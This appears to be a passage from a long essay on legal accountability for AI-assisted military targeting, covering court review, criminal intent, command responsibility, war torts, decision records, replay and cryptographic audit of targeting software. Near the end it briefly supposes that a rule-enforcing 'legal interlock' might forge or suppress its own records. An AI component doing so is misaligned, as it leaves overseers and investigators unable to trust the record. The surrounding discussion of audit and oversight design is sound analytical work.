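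Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote the Just Security article on the double black box and a 2025 book with the same title. She worries about the combination of official secrecy and opaque software. A judge or legislator may not know that officials used a program, and officials who want to explain a decision may not know how the program reached its result.

Deeks expects courts to help only a little. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a 2026 lecture in which she described courts as reactive because they have to wait for someone to bring a case. She therefore relies mainly on Congress and the executive. She proposes a general law on high-risk systems, a requirement that the president personally approve some uses, and a joint committee of Congress with permanent expert staff to study AI. She also wants government lawyers involved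 before an agency chooses its data and model. She prefers such procedures to substantive limits because politicians find them easier to agree on.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Faiza Patel (2025) accepts most of its diagnosis but doubts some of its remedies. Existing laws require the president to notify Congress of distinct events, such as a covert operation. A targeting program may run all day and produce thousands of results, so Congress would have to decide which of them count as events. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, since they are pressing it to use more AI. Anthropic's refusal to lift its restriction on fully autonomous weapons is at least one exception, though it came after her review.

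Deeks and Patel also disagree about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which already handles secret technology and approves some wiretaps in closed proceedings. Deeks expects its judges to ask about the training data and error rates of any AI involved. Patel isn't sure they would, and suggests that Congress require agencies to disclose this information when they apply for a wiretap.

For targeting, the most useful model may be the court's work on a larger surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad, which had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024. The judges periodically review the programme's ground rules but don't approve each target. A similar court could examine the threshold, labels and test results of targeting software every few months without ruling on individual attacks. Even if Congress told American judges to review those choices, they might still call some of them political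 questions, because Griffith held that a statute cannot give courts the power to decide such questions.

### What a willing court could do

Suppose a court has accepted a case about the air strike described earlier, on a workshop whose owner may have repaired phones. The owner's sister says he had no connection to any armed group. The government says both the intelligence and the software are secret.

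The judge could hold a closed hearing, which British civil courts have been able to do in national security cases since 2013. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party but normally can't discuss the secret evidence with them. The secrecy protects sources, but it can hide mistakes. If the secret file mentions a suspicious phone, the sister might know that it belonged to a customer, but the advocate may not be allowed to ask her. Giving her a summary that leaves out how the army found the phone would sometimes solve this.

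The judge could also order the government to produce specific records, such as the inputs, the score, the threshold on that day and the time the officer opened the drone footage. A narrow order is harder to resist than a demand for everything about the program, and it makes it easier to see which documents the government is withholding.

Judges don't have to understand the model themselves, because they can appoint an engineer with a security clearance to answer specific questions, such as whether the model also flags other phone repairers. The engineer could answer these in a page, and most of that page might be safe to publish.

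Finally, a judge can shift the burden of proof. The sister would normally have to prove that the attack was unlawful, although the army holds nearly all the evidence. Once she has made a credible case, the judge can require the army to show that it had good grounds. If the army refuses to produce the file, the judge may infer that the file would not have helped the army's case.

A human rights court has already ruled for a claimant while the CIA's files on his case stayed secret. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonia had seized him by mistake and handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because of state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights heard his case against Macedonia, shifted the burden of proof to the government, accepted his account and awarded him damages.

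Shifting the burden means a government may lose a case it deserved to win because it can't reveal a source without endangering that person's life. That seems tolerable if the result is a payment to a bereaved family, but it would be harder to accept if the court ordered the army to stop using a system in the middle of a war.

### The case for restraint

The judges who dismissed the American cases had serious reasons. Decisions to attack involve predictions about an enemy, which judges are not trained to make. Judges also see the case afterwards, when it is known who was in the building that was hit. Griffith stressed that voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces, but not federal judges. He also warned that the government could use a court's approval to make a political decision look neutral. A court that hears only the government's evidence and almost always agrees with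 it could do harm in this way.

A judge would be too slow to approve a strike on a moving lorry, but speed hardly matters when a court reviews an attack that happened three years ago or a threshold the army will use for months. Secrecy is a stronger objection because leaks can kill people, but American criminal courts already handle classified evidence, and Collyer read some in Kareem's case.

Judges are least competent to assess whether a strike helps to win a war. They are much better able to decide whether an officer checked what a building was used for, because courts assess evidence and reasonable care every day. The MH17 ruling dealt with this kind of question. The bin Ali Jaber family could not use elections to hold the American government to account, because they could not vote in the United States, and even citizens can't hold a government to account for attacks it won't acknowledge.

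Courts have good reasons to leave strategy and urgent decisions to the armed forces, but those reasons don't justify refusing every claim about a past attack merely because the attack was military.

### What opacity adds

Opaque software mostly raises barriers that lawsuits over the use of force already faced. The El-Shifa lawsuit failed even though no learned model is known to have been involved, and the *Vincennes* lawsuit, which concerned a system from the 1980s, also failed.

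Standing is harder to show when a model selects the target, because the claimant has fewer ways to find out why he was chosen. An officer who adds a man to a list may remember the reason and later tell a journalist or an inquiry, but a model's selection may involve no such officer. In a signature strike, the government may not know the man's name, so it could truthfully say that he was never on a list.

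A government can also keep more of the process secret by arguing that anyone who knew the algorithm's inputs or threshold could avoid being flagged. This is sometimes true, but the argument also lets officials hide a policy choice, such as how many civilians they are prepared to list by mistake, as a technical secret.

Opacity adds a new difficulty in claims that depend on why the system selected someone. Kareem argued that listing him for his journalism would violate his right to free speech. If an official had written "hostile reporter" beside his name, the note would have been strong evidence. A model might give him a high score because he travels to front lines and telephones commanders, even without information about who is a journalist. An engineer could run the records of 100 known reporters through the model and compare their scores with those of other frequent travellers. The comparison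 could reveal a bias against reporters in general, but it might not establish why the model selected Kareem.

A claimant who has to prove the reason will then lose, but a government that has to show lawful grounds will need other evidence against the man.

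## Criminal courts and personal responsibility

A civil judge can sometimes make a government prove that it had good grounds for an attack, but a criminal prosecutor has to prove every part of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's state of mind. If an attack began with a wrong output from software, the state of mind is often the hardest part to prove, because the person who approved the attack may sincerely have believed the output was correct.

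### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. The United States, Israel and Russia have not joined, but the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. Unless another rule provides otherwise, Article 30 of the statute requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have interpreted as near certainty. He has knowledge of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

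Suppose an officer approves a strike on a house because software wrongly lists it as an arms depot. He means to attack the house but doesn't know that the people inside are civilians, so he has not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate war crime, but it also requires him to know about the harm. He lacks the required knowledge even if his mistake was unreasonable, although judges are then less likely to believe he made it.

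Long target lists make this harder to apply. If an officer approves 100 names and believes that the software is right about 90 per cent of people, the chance that all 100 are fighters is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. He is practically certain that at least one is a civilian, although he thinks each one is probably a fighter. A prosecutor could call this knowledge, and the defence would reply that the officer did not aim any single attack at a civilian. No international court appears to have ruled on such a case.

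The ICTY used a wider standard in the trial of Stanislav Galić. Additional Protocol I makes it a serious crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and the judges held that this includes recklessness but not mere negligence. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, a reckless person isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, while a negligent person doesn't think about it. The UN mission's finding on Minab also relied on recklessness.

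| The officer's state of mind | Article 30 | "Wilful" standard |
|---|---|---|
| He knew the people were civilians and used the output as a pretext | Guilty | Guilty |
| He knew the software often flagged civilians in this district and attacked without checking | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| He never thought about how often it was wrong | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| He knew it had tested well and checked recent footage | Not guilty | Not guilty |

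The second and third officers differ in whether they thought about the risk, which a prosecutor usually has to infer. An army's own procedures can help. According to an article in the law journal JUSTICE, IDF commanders must consider the sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted communications behind a proposed target. If an officer knew of such a rule and the log shows that he opened none of this material, the judges may infer that he accepted the risk of a mistake, although laziness could also explain why he didn't open it.

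Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) warns that intent, knowledge and recklessness become especially difficult to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably. But unpredictability can also help the prosecution, because an officer who releases a weapon over a crowded market, knowing that he can't predict what it will do, has accepted a serious risk.

### Command responsibility

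A commander can also be guilty of crimes that he neither committed nor ordered. This principle goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out the ICC's modern version. The prosecutor must prove that forces under the commander committed a crime as a result of his failure to control them properly, and must also prove three things about him.

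The commander must have had **effective control**, meaning the ability in practice to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank alone is not enough, since a general whose troops have stopped obeying him may have no control over them.

The commander must have **known, or should have known** in the circumstances, that his forces were committing crimes or were about to. The "should have known" test is close to negligence, so it is wider than Article 30. The ICTY's rule was narrower. Its appeal ruling on the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, cited in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), rejected a negligence test and required that the commander had information that actually put him on notice.

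Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for his troops' crimes only if he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop them, or to report them to the authorities for prosecution. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered what he could do about his troops while he was in another country.

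These rules are hard to apply when the "subordinate" is an autonomous weapon, mainly because a machine can't form intent and so commits no crime for which the commander could be responsible. The commander also can't punish it. He may have effective control when he switches it on but lose it a second later if the weapon attacks faster than he can react. Malik and colleagues, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, add that such a system may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. A 2015 Human Rights Watch report on fully autonomous weapons examined the same elements.

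The commander could still be guilty of his own crime, for example if he sent the weapon into a town knowing it could not tell buses from troop carriers. He could also be responsible for crimes by his human subordinates. If his officers recklessly approve lists of civilians, they may be committing crimes under the wider standard, and he must stop them once he learns of it. The ICRC's commentary adds that failing to seek precise information should at least lead to disciplinary action, and a military court may be able to punish it as neglect of duty.

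### Gotovina and the 200-metre margin

Judges can sometimes infer what a commander intended from the pattern of his attacks. In August 1995 Croatia's army recaptured the Serb-held Krajina region in Operation Storm. Its artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac, and at least 20,000 Serb civilians fled. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried General Ante Gotovina, who commanded the army in that sector, and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, for taking part in a plan to drive out the Serbs.

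The gunners had no written order to shell civilians. On 2 August, Gotovina ordered them to put the four towns "under artillery fire", which could have meant either the whole towns or the military targets in them. The trial judges therefore studied where the shells had landed. If a shell fell within 200 metres of a military target, they assumed that the gunners had aimed at that target. They treated every shell that fell farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack because, as the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* explains, they thought a miss of more than 200 metres could not be an accident. In April 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Markač to 18.

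Three witnesses had testified about accuracy, and none gave a figure of 200 metres. Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, said a comparable gun firing from 14.5 kilometres could miss by up to 55 metres in range because of internal factors, and by another 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind speed. Rajčić, the Croatian artillery chief, gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun 26 kilometres away. Leslie, an officer who had served with the UN in Knin, considered a first shot within 400 metres acceptable.

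Konings's figures show why the judges needed to explain their number. If three external factors each cause their maximum error in the same direction, the total error is 235 metres. If the errors are independent and partly cancel out, a standard calculation gives about 118 metres. Both figures are for a gun little more than half as far from its target as the guns that shelled Knin.

Gotovina's lawyers told the appeal judges that the trial judges had invented the rule, as tportal's *Gotovina defence* (2012) reported. The appeal judges essentially agreed, holding in November that the trial judges had linked the margin to no evidence and given no reasons for it (ICTY, 2012). The trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had considered factors such as wind, but they had not accounted for these factors themselves. They had also used one margin for all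 four towns, although the guns' firing distances varied by up to eight kilometres. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in adopting the margin.

The judges split three to two over whether the convictions could stand without a reliable margin of error for the shelling. The majority held that, without one, it could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. Some shells in Knin might have been meant for passing tanks and trucks. The defence had said that only 13 shells landed outside a 400-metre margin, and the prosecution had not disputed this. The remaining evidence was ambiguous. Some artillery reports were incomplete or in code, and many witnesses in Knin had little artillery training and had been trying to stay alive. Gotovina had said at a planning meeting that his forces could destroy Knin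 in a few hours, but he might only have been describing their strength.

The alleged plan depended mainly on the unlawful shelling, so the majority acquitted both men on all counts. The SENSE Center, an archive on the tribunal, records that Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. They did not accept that the 200-metre margin was so central to the trial judges' findings.

The majority was right about the margin of error, but the conclusion it drew is less clearly right. The trial judges had found that a few shells in Knin fell too far from any fixed military target for a plausible error to explain them. Even an unknown margin of error has limits, so the majority's conclusion depends largely on how likely it was that the gunners could see and fire at moving vehicles.

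The trial judges' method could also work for software, because they did not need to know the gunners' reasons. The appeal judges objected to the number the trial judges used, but not to studying the pattern. Suppose tests show that 2 per cent of the targets a system selects in a certain kind of district are civilian. If an army attacks 500 targets there, about ten should be civilian, but investigators find 60. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Someone may have lowered the system's threshold for selecting targets, or kept using the system after conditions changed. The prosecutor would still have to show who did so and what that person knew. The court would also have to explain why 2 per cent was the right figure for that version of the software in that district.

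### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be no guilty person to find. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", and in 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. The developers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in use.
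3. The commander who deploys it can't either.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. So nobody is responsible for the civilians it kills.

Sparrow added that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

One reply is that those who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible because they chose to use it. Someone who lights a fire in a dry forest is responsible for lighting it, even though they can't predict where it will spread. This argument is convincing if the weapon was poorly tested, but much less so if it was reliable and the accident was very unlikely.

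Another reply is that developers, testers and commanders can share the responsibility. This works well for moral blame and compensation. According to Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, the law on civil wrongs and state responsibility does not require the same guilty mind as criminal law. But criminal courts judge each defendant separately, so many small faults may not add up to one crime.

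A third reply is that the first premise demands too much, since negligence is enough for responsibility. A driver who never checks his brakes is to blame for a crash he didn't foresee, and many countries punish negligent killing in peacetime. War crimes law mostly doesn't punish negligence, apart from the "should have known" rule for commanders. States could change the law, although soldiers might then face prison for honest mistakes made under fire.

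These replies cover every death except those for which nobody was even careless. Such deaths also occur when the fin of a guided bomb breaks, and few people think this makes guided bombs unethical. It would also be unjust to imprison someone just so that somebody is held responsible. The more practical danger is that, if criminal liability depends on awareness of risk, officers benefit from not finding out how often their software is wrong.

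### Bathaee on intent and causation

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that opaque models cause trouble well beyond criminal law. He says courts prove intent from what people say and write, but an opaque model provides no such record of its reasons. Some legal tests ask whether a person intended a result, such as manipulating a market, but a user who can't predict the model's decisions may not have intended any particular one. Other tests examine the grounds for a decision, which nobody can state when an opaque model made it. Causation often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and he thinks nobody can prove that it was if the developers couldn't know what the model would do.

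Bathaee's examples come from American fields such as securities and competition law, and his argument is weaker when applied to attacks. An officer's messages and changes to a threshold can reveal his intent even if nobody understands how the model works. Bathaee is also too quick to infer that harm is unforeseeable because a model's outputs are unpredictable. Test results can show that a system will misidentify some lorries, even if nobody can predict which ones.

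He proposes a sliding scale based on how independently the software acts. If it only assists a person, courts should look mainly at what that person intended and could foresee. If the software acts alone, liability should be easier to establish, and courts should look at how transparent it was, what limits people set and how closely they monitored it. He rejects strict liability, under which whoever uses the software pays for any harm without proof of fault. He argues that people can't take precautions against harm they can't foresee, and that the risk of large payments would drive small firms out of the market.

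### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes making states strictly liable for what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. She first proposed this for autonomous weapons, because they may kill civilians unlawfully without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Her answer to Bathaee's point about precautions is that a state that can't prevent every mistake can still decide where and how often to use a weapon, and will use it less if it has to pay for each mistake.

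Under rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body, adopted in 2001, states are already responsible for breaches of their international obligations (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). This applies whether a soldier or a program fired, because a state is responsible for whatever its armed forces do. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) also considers acts and omissions during the development of these weapons.

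But the state owes nothing if the attack was lawful, as Hathaway and Squires (2026) point out in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) therefore widened her proposal to cover civilian harm from lawful attacks too, whatever the weapon.

States might accept paying more readily than they accept blame. In 1996 the United States, without admitting fault, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. But Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that liability without fault would probably upset the balance of interests in the law of war. A rich army might also treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, and a poor army might be unable to pay. Families would still face the existing barriers to claims in national courts unless states removed them, and most international courts need a state's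 consent. Crootof has suggested a special tribunal, with independent lawyers who could bring cases for victims.

### A family on a farm road

In an invented case, an army has a small autonomous aircraft that searches for lorries carrying rocket launchers and dives into them. In recent tests on similar farmland, it attacked two of 400 civilian lorries. A commander reads the results, confirms that the villages are empty and releases the aircraft for one hour over a strip of fields from which the enemy has been firing rockets. A family of five drives back to fetch its belongings in a lorry carrying steel irrigation pipes, and the aircraft kills them all. Engineers suspect that it mistook the pipes for launch tubes but can't confirm this.

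A prosecutor would probably have no case against the commander. He didn't know civilians were there, and he wasn't reckless, because the risk was small and he had taken reasonable steps to keep it that way. Article 28 doesn't apply because no subordinate committed a crime. Unless a developer hid a known fault, this is a true responsibility gap.

Bathaee would be right that nobody could prove intent, but that is because nobody intended the deaths, which would be just as true if the model were transparent. Causation is also straightforward, since the weapon killed the family and the tests had shown that it sometimes attacked civilian lorries. His sliding scale might support either outcome. The weapon was opaque and acted alone, which favours liability, but the commander had set strict limits, which counts against it.

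The army could argue that the attack was lawful and that it owes nothing. Under war torts, the family's relatives would only have to show that the victims were civilians and that the state's weapon killed them. The state would pay, but it could do so without finding out about the pipes.

Suppose the weapon had killed two farmers carrying pipes the week before, and the commander had read the reports. If he released it again over fields where farmers were still working, he would probably be reckless. He could not excuse himself by saying that nobody understands the model, because he already knew that it attacked lorries carrying pipes. If his superior had also read the reports and let him continue, Article 28 might apply after all, provided the court accepted recklessness as enough for the commander's crime.

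## Records and tests that let a reviewer check a decision

In the last example, the case against the commander depends on proof that he had read the reports about the two farmers before he released the aircraft again. That proof would probably come from the decision record, which contains the data, model version, settings, outputs and human actions behind one attack. An army has to plan how to preserve this record when it buys the software, because some of the material disappears within days and some is destroyed with the weapon.

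### What the record contains

The table sets out an imaginary record for the strike on the workshop, which scored 0.87.

| Field | Workshop strike | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and its age | Drone footage from three nights, the latest nine hours old | Did the officer do everything feasible to verify the target? |
| Database entries and their sources | Three phones linked to suspects, with the analyst, date and source for each link | Was the intelligence reliable, and who is responsible if it wasn't? |
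| Model version | Version 12, in use for 11 days | Had lawyers and testers examined this version? |
| Settings and who approved them | Threshold of 0.80, which a named colonel had lowered from 0.90 six days earlier | Who made this policy, and did they have the authority? |
| Output and its confidence | Score of 0.87; zero to two expected civilian deaths | What could a reasonable commander have expected? |
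| Alternatives shown | Two sizes of bomb, and a strike by day or by night | Could the officer have reduced the risk to civilians? |
| Human actions and times | Opened the file at 21:04, opened the footage at 21:05, approved at 21:11 | Did he judge the attack himself? |

A database entry should show both when it was made and the date of the evidence behind it, because a clerk may have copied it into a new system yesterday from a file that relies on a seven-year-old photograph. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about statutes. Legislatures sometimes change rules retrospectively, so a legal record has to show both the date on which a rule applied and the version that the computer used. Armies also correct their databases after mistakes. If they relabel a building as a school and overwrite the old entry, the database will no longer show an investigator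 what the targeting staff saw.

The record should include what the officer saw as well as what the model produced. If his screen showed a red square instead of a numerical score, he couldn't have known that the workshop had scored lower than most of that day's targets. The record should also include the alternatives the software offered, because if it offered only one bomb, whoever designed the menu had already narrowed his choice.

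None of these fields contains the officer's reasons. Before he approves the strike, he should write two or three sentences himself on what he thinks the building is and why the risk to the couple next door is acceptable.

### Replaying the decision

A blog article from the LSE, the London School of Economics, argues that a computer's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats, because people can inspect the program. They can also run it again. A replay of the workshop decision would go as follows:

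1. An engineer loads the stored model and settings on a separate computer with no connection to live databases.
2. She runs the model on the stored inputs. If the score is again 0.87, the record probably contains everything that determined it. If the score is different, something is missing or somebody has altered it.
3. She changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Without the phone data the score falls to 0.74. If she restores the old threshold of 0.90 instead, the score stays at 0.87 but the workshop drops off the target list.
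4. She makes the same change for every other case. Suppose the software listed 140 sites that day and would have listed 55 under the old threshold. The colonel's change then accounts for the other 85, and the reviewer knows which attacks to examine next.

Replay can fail because many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may produce a different recommendation. Engineers can save the "seed", a starting number that makes the program repeat the same random choices. They also have to save every run. Otherwise an officer who dislikes a recommendation can rerun the program until he gets one he likes, and store only that.

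A reviewer can replay a decision on the model that made it only if the army has kept that version. If a system keeps learning while it is in use, the army needs a copy from the time of each attack. Small differences between processors can also change the last decimal places of a score, which could change the decision if the score is very close to the threshold.

Video takes a lot of storage, so a unit may keep the model's score and delete the pictures. A reviewer can then check whether the score exceeded the threshold, but not whether the model mistook a drainpipe for a mortar tube. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera and memory. It can transmit pictures until impact unless jamming cuts the link. The unit that launched it should still have the model, the settings and the boundaries of the search area. An investigator could use these to reconstruct the drone's instructions,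 but not what its camera recorded in the last few seconds.

Even a perfect replay covers only the software, because nobody can rerun the officer.

### Proving that nobody changed the record

An army will often refuse to publish its records, but it can still let outsiders check that it hasn't altered them. The usual method is a cryptographic commitment, which binds the army to a file's contents without revealing them.

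On the night of the strike, a computer runs the record through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody can feasibly work back from the digest to the file. The army gives the digest to an outsider, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. Two years later, a judge with a security clearance receives the record, calculates its digest and compares it with the original to check whether the record has been changed.

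The army should add a long random number to the file before calculating the digest. If it committed to a threshold of 0.80 without one, an outsider could calculate the digests of all 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

Each record can also include the digest of the one before it. As long as an outsider holds the digests, the army can't remove a record or insert a back-dated one without being detected. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system that prevents back-dating even when both the records and the rules are secret. Commitments can also cover training data, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). An army that had labelled rescue workers as fighters then couldn't relabel them after a scandal and claim that the data had always been correct.

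A matching digest shows that the file hasn't changed since the outsider received the digest, but it doesn't show that the record was true to begin with.

### Proving which rule the army applied

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. Suppose an army commits to its model and threshold on Monday, and to the workshop's data on Thursday. The army can later prove that Monday's model, run on Thursday's data, gave a score above Monday's threshold. The person checking the proof doesn't learn the model, the data, the score or the threshold.

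In outline, the army's computer turns the calculation into a long list of equations, one for each small step. It encodes them so that an error in any step shows up at almost every point the checker might test. The checker then tests a few points at random, which would almost certainly expose any cheating.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol for "accountable algorithms" that combines commitments with these proofs. Its log lets the public verify that every decision followed the same policy. Because the army committed to its threshold on Monday, it couldn't lower the threshold on Thursday to include one particular man and then claim it had always been that low. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same techniques to secret surveillance orders in the United States. Judges, police and companies publish commitments and prove that their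 actions are consistent with one another, and the system is efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary.

Proofs about neural networks take more computing. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a paper on self-driving vehicles, cites a method that needs 20 to 30 seconds to produce a proof for VGG16, an image-recognition network. This is too slow for a car in traffic, but a reviewer can wait. At 30 seconds each, one computer could produce proofs for 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. VGG16 dates from 2014, and larger models would take longer. According to *Artemis* (2024), proving that the model is the one its owner committed to is becoming a significant part of the computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) considers full zero-knowledge auditing most appropriate for audits on demand, which is how an investigator would use it.

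Cryptographic work on weapons mostly concerns arms control. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe. Researchers have since developed zero-knowledge methods for checking nuclear warheads by physical measurement. These methods help verify what weapons a state has, but they don't show how it chose a target. There seems to be little published work of this kind on decisions to attack, and Blycha and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs only as a possible extension of their scheme.

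Such a proof also can't show that the rule was lawful, so someone with authority still has to see the rule. An army could commit to a threshold that puts more civilians than fighters on its list, and then prove that it had applied that threshold to everyone.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, its chance of getting *n* trials right in a row would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. A higher error rate would make an error-free result even less likely. So about 300 trials without an error support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is under 1 per cent.

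One mistake raises the required number of trials to 473. Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials with no mistakes.

An error rate of 1 per cent may be far too high. In the earlier example of a district with ten rocket launchers and 2,000 civilian lorries, software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the civilian lorries would flag 20 of them. To support a claim that it would flag fewer than one of the 2,000 on average, testers would have to show it about 6,000 civilian lorries without a false alarm. They would also need many different lorries, because driving the same three past a camera 100 times each gives 300 trials but mostly tests how the software handles those three.

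Strictly speaking, a model's test record starts again whenever developers retrain it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) warn in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that one review before deployment isn't enough for software that changes afterwards. The software's use can change too. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting, so tests of the original tool would be weak evidence of how well it works for targeting.

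The calculation also assumes that the cases in the field resemble those in the tests. Assaad and Dorsey think it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield, since battlefields differ in terrain, population and the movements of civilians. They add that simulations can't fully reproduce battle conditions. Even 6,000 perfect trials with ordinary lorries on a test range are therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform in a bombed city, where some lorries are piled high with a fleeing family's belongings.

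An army can reduce this problem by testing the software where it intends to use it. It could run the software over the district for a week without attacking anything, while analysts check a random sample of the vehicles the software flagged and another of those it ignored. A commander may not want to take the time, and the results would go out of date as the fighting moved.

The choice of what to measure in a test matters as much as the number of trials. The Pentagon told Congress that new software, including an AI assistant called AskSage, had reportedly cut the time taken to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Opinio Juris points out that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

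### The legal interlock

In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed a "legal interlock", a component that checks each action an AI system is about to take against human-approved rules and blocks any action that breaks them. For a weapon, these would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan. The interlock is part of a larger scheme, designed mainly for business, in which a registered person or organisation is accountable for each AI system.

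The interlock can allow an action, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to a central system that has information the interlock lacks. In a weapon, the rules would run on a dedicated chip, so they would still apply if jamming cut the link. The weapon's authority to attack would end at the time and boundary the commander had set. Some kinds of attack could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. A learned model could make the verdict stricter but never turn a denial into permission.

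The interlock records each verdict with the time, the version of the rule and a digest of the data. A coded rule always gives the same verdict on the same input, so a reviewer can replay the decision exactly. If a person or a model judged whether a vaguer standard was met, the replay takes that judgement as given, so it reproduces the verdict even if the judgement was absurd.

It is easy to code rules about measurable things, such as the search area, the type of target or the age of the newest image. Proportionality is much harder. A programmer might start by denying any attack with more than five expected civilian deaths, but that rule leaves out the value of the target. She could then give each target a value, say 1 for a cook and 10 for a rocket launcher, and allow one civilian death for every two points. The code would then allow no expected civilian deaths in an attack on the cook and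 up to five in an attack on the launcher. But a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town matters far more than one that has run out of rockets, and she can't write a clause for every situation. If she lets an officer enter the value of each target, the code will work, but only because he has already made most of the judgement himself, and she will still have chosen how many points justify each civilian death.

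Blycha and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the legal standard in ordinary words and attaching a coded rule that need not mean the same thing. For example, "The harm must not be excessive" could be paired with a rule that refers any attack with an expected civilian death to the commander. They say judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer. Assaad and Dorsey similarly doubt that it is technically possible to build safeguards for proportionality into a system.

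An interlock can enforce limits around the judgement, but the fact that it permits an attack is no evidence that the attack was proportionate. It can also wrongly block an attack that would have saved many lives, so it may be better to escalate cases just over a limit. It can't restrict anything its rules leave out, such as later deaths from a power cut if the limit covers only deaths from the blast.

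Blycha and colleagues want the interlock to block intelligence whose source or digest it can't verify. This would stop a forged file, but it would probably have let through the entry that listed the school in Minab as a military site, because that entry came from the military's own database and there is no sign that anyone had tampered with it.

Blycha and colleagues have no results yet, though simulations are under way. Their paper works through only one military mission, a fictional search and rescue by drone in the mountains. The closest evidence it cites comes from an Australian study that put a fixed layer of rules around four language models. The rules improved every model across about 12,600 answers to questions about public administration. The study's recommendations exclude systems that act with high autonomy, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Blycha and colleagues also acknowledge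 that an interlock might forge or suppress its own records, and they have not yet reported how much it slows each action.

### Approval without judgement

The workshop record shows that the officer had the footage open for six minutes before he approved the strike, but not whether he watched it closely. Even if he did, a reviewer can't tell from the record whether the mortar tubes persuaded him or the score had already done so.

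A reviewer may never see the record. If the Pentagon had given Congress digests of its Minab files on the day of the attack, it could not have altered the files unnoticed, but it could still have refused to hand them over. Officers may also write less if they expect a prosecutor to read it. Blycha and colleagues base access to their system's recordings on the rules for cockpit voice recordings in aviation. Those recordings are for accident investigations, and any other use requires a court or similar authority to decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Armies could adopt this rule, but if the army itself were the authority, bereaved families would probably see very little of the record.

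The record may also make a formality look like a decision. Three hundred approvals at 20 seconds each, with no refusals, would be strong evidence that nobody was judging the cases. But once officers know that investigators check review times, they can leave each file open for five minutes. Under the interlock scheme, too many escalated cases would lead to a second approver or tighter limits on the system, and every approval would include the approver's name. Its designers concede that they can't control how carefully the approver thinks. Naming the approver may also shift blame to a lieutenant who was given forty files an hour, so the record should include the order that set his pace.

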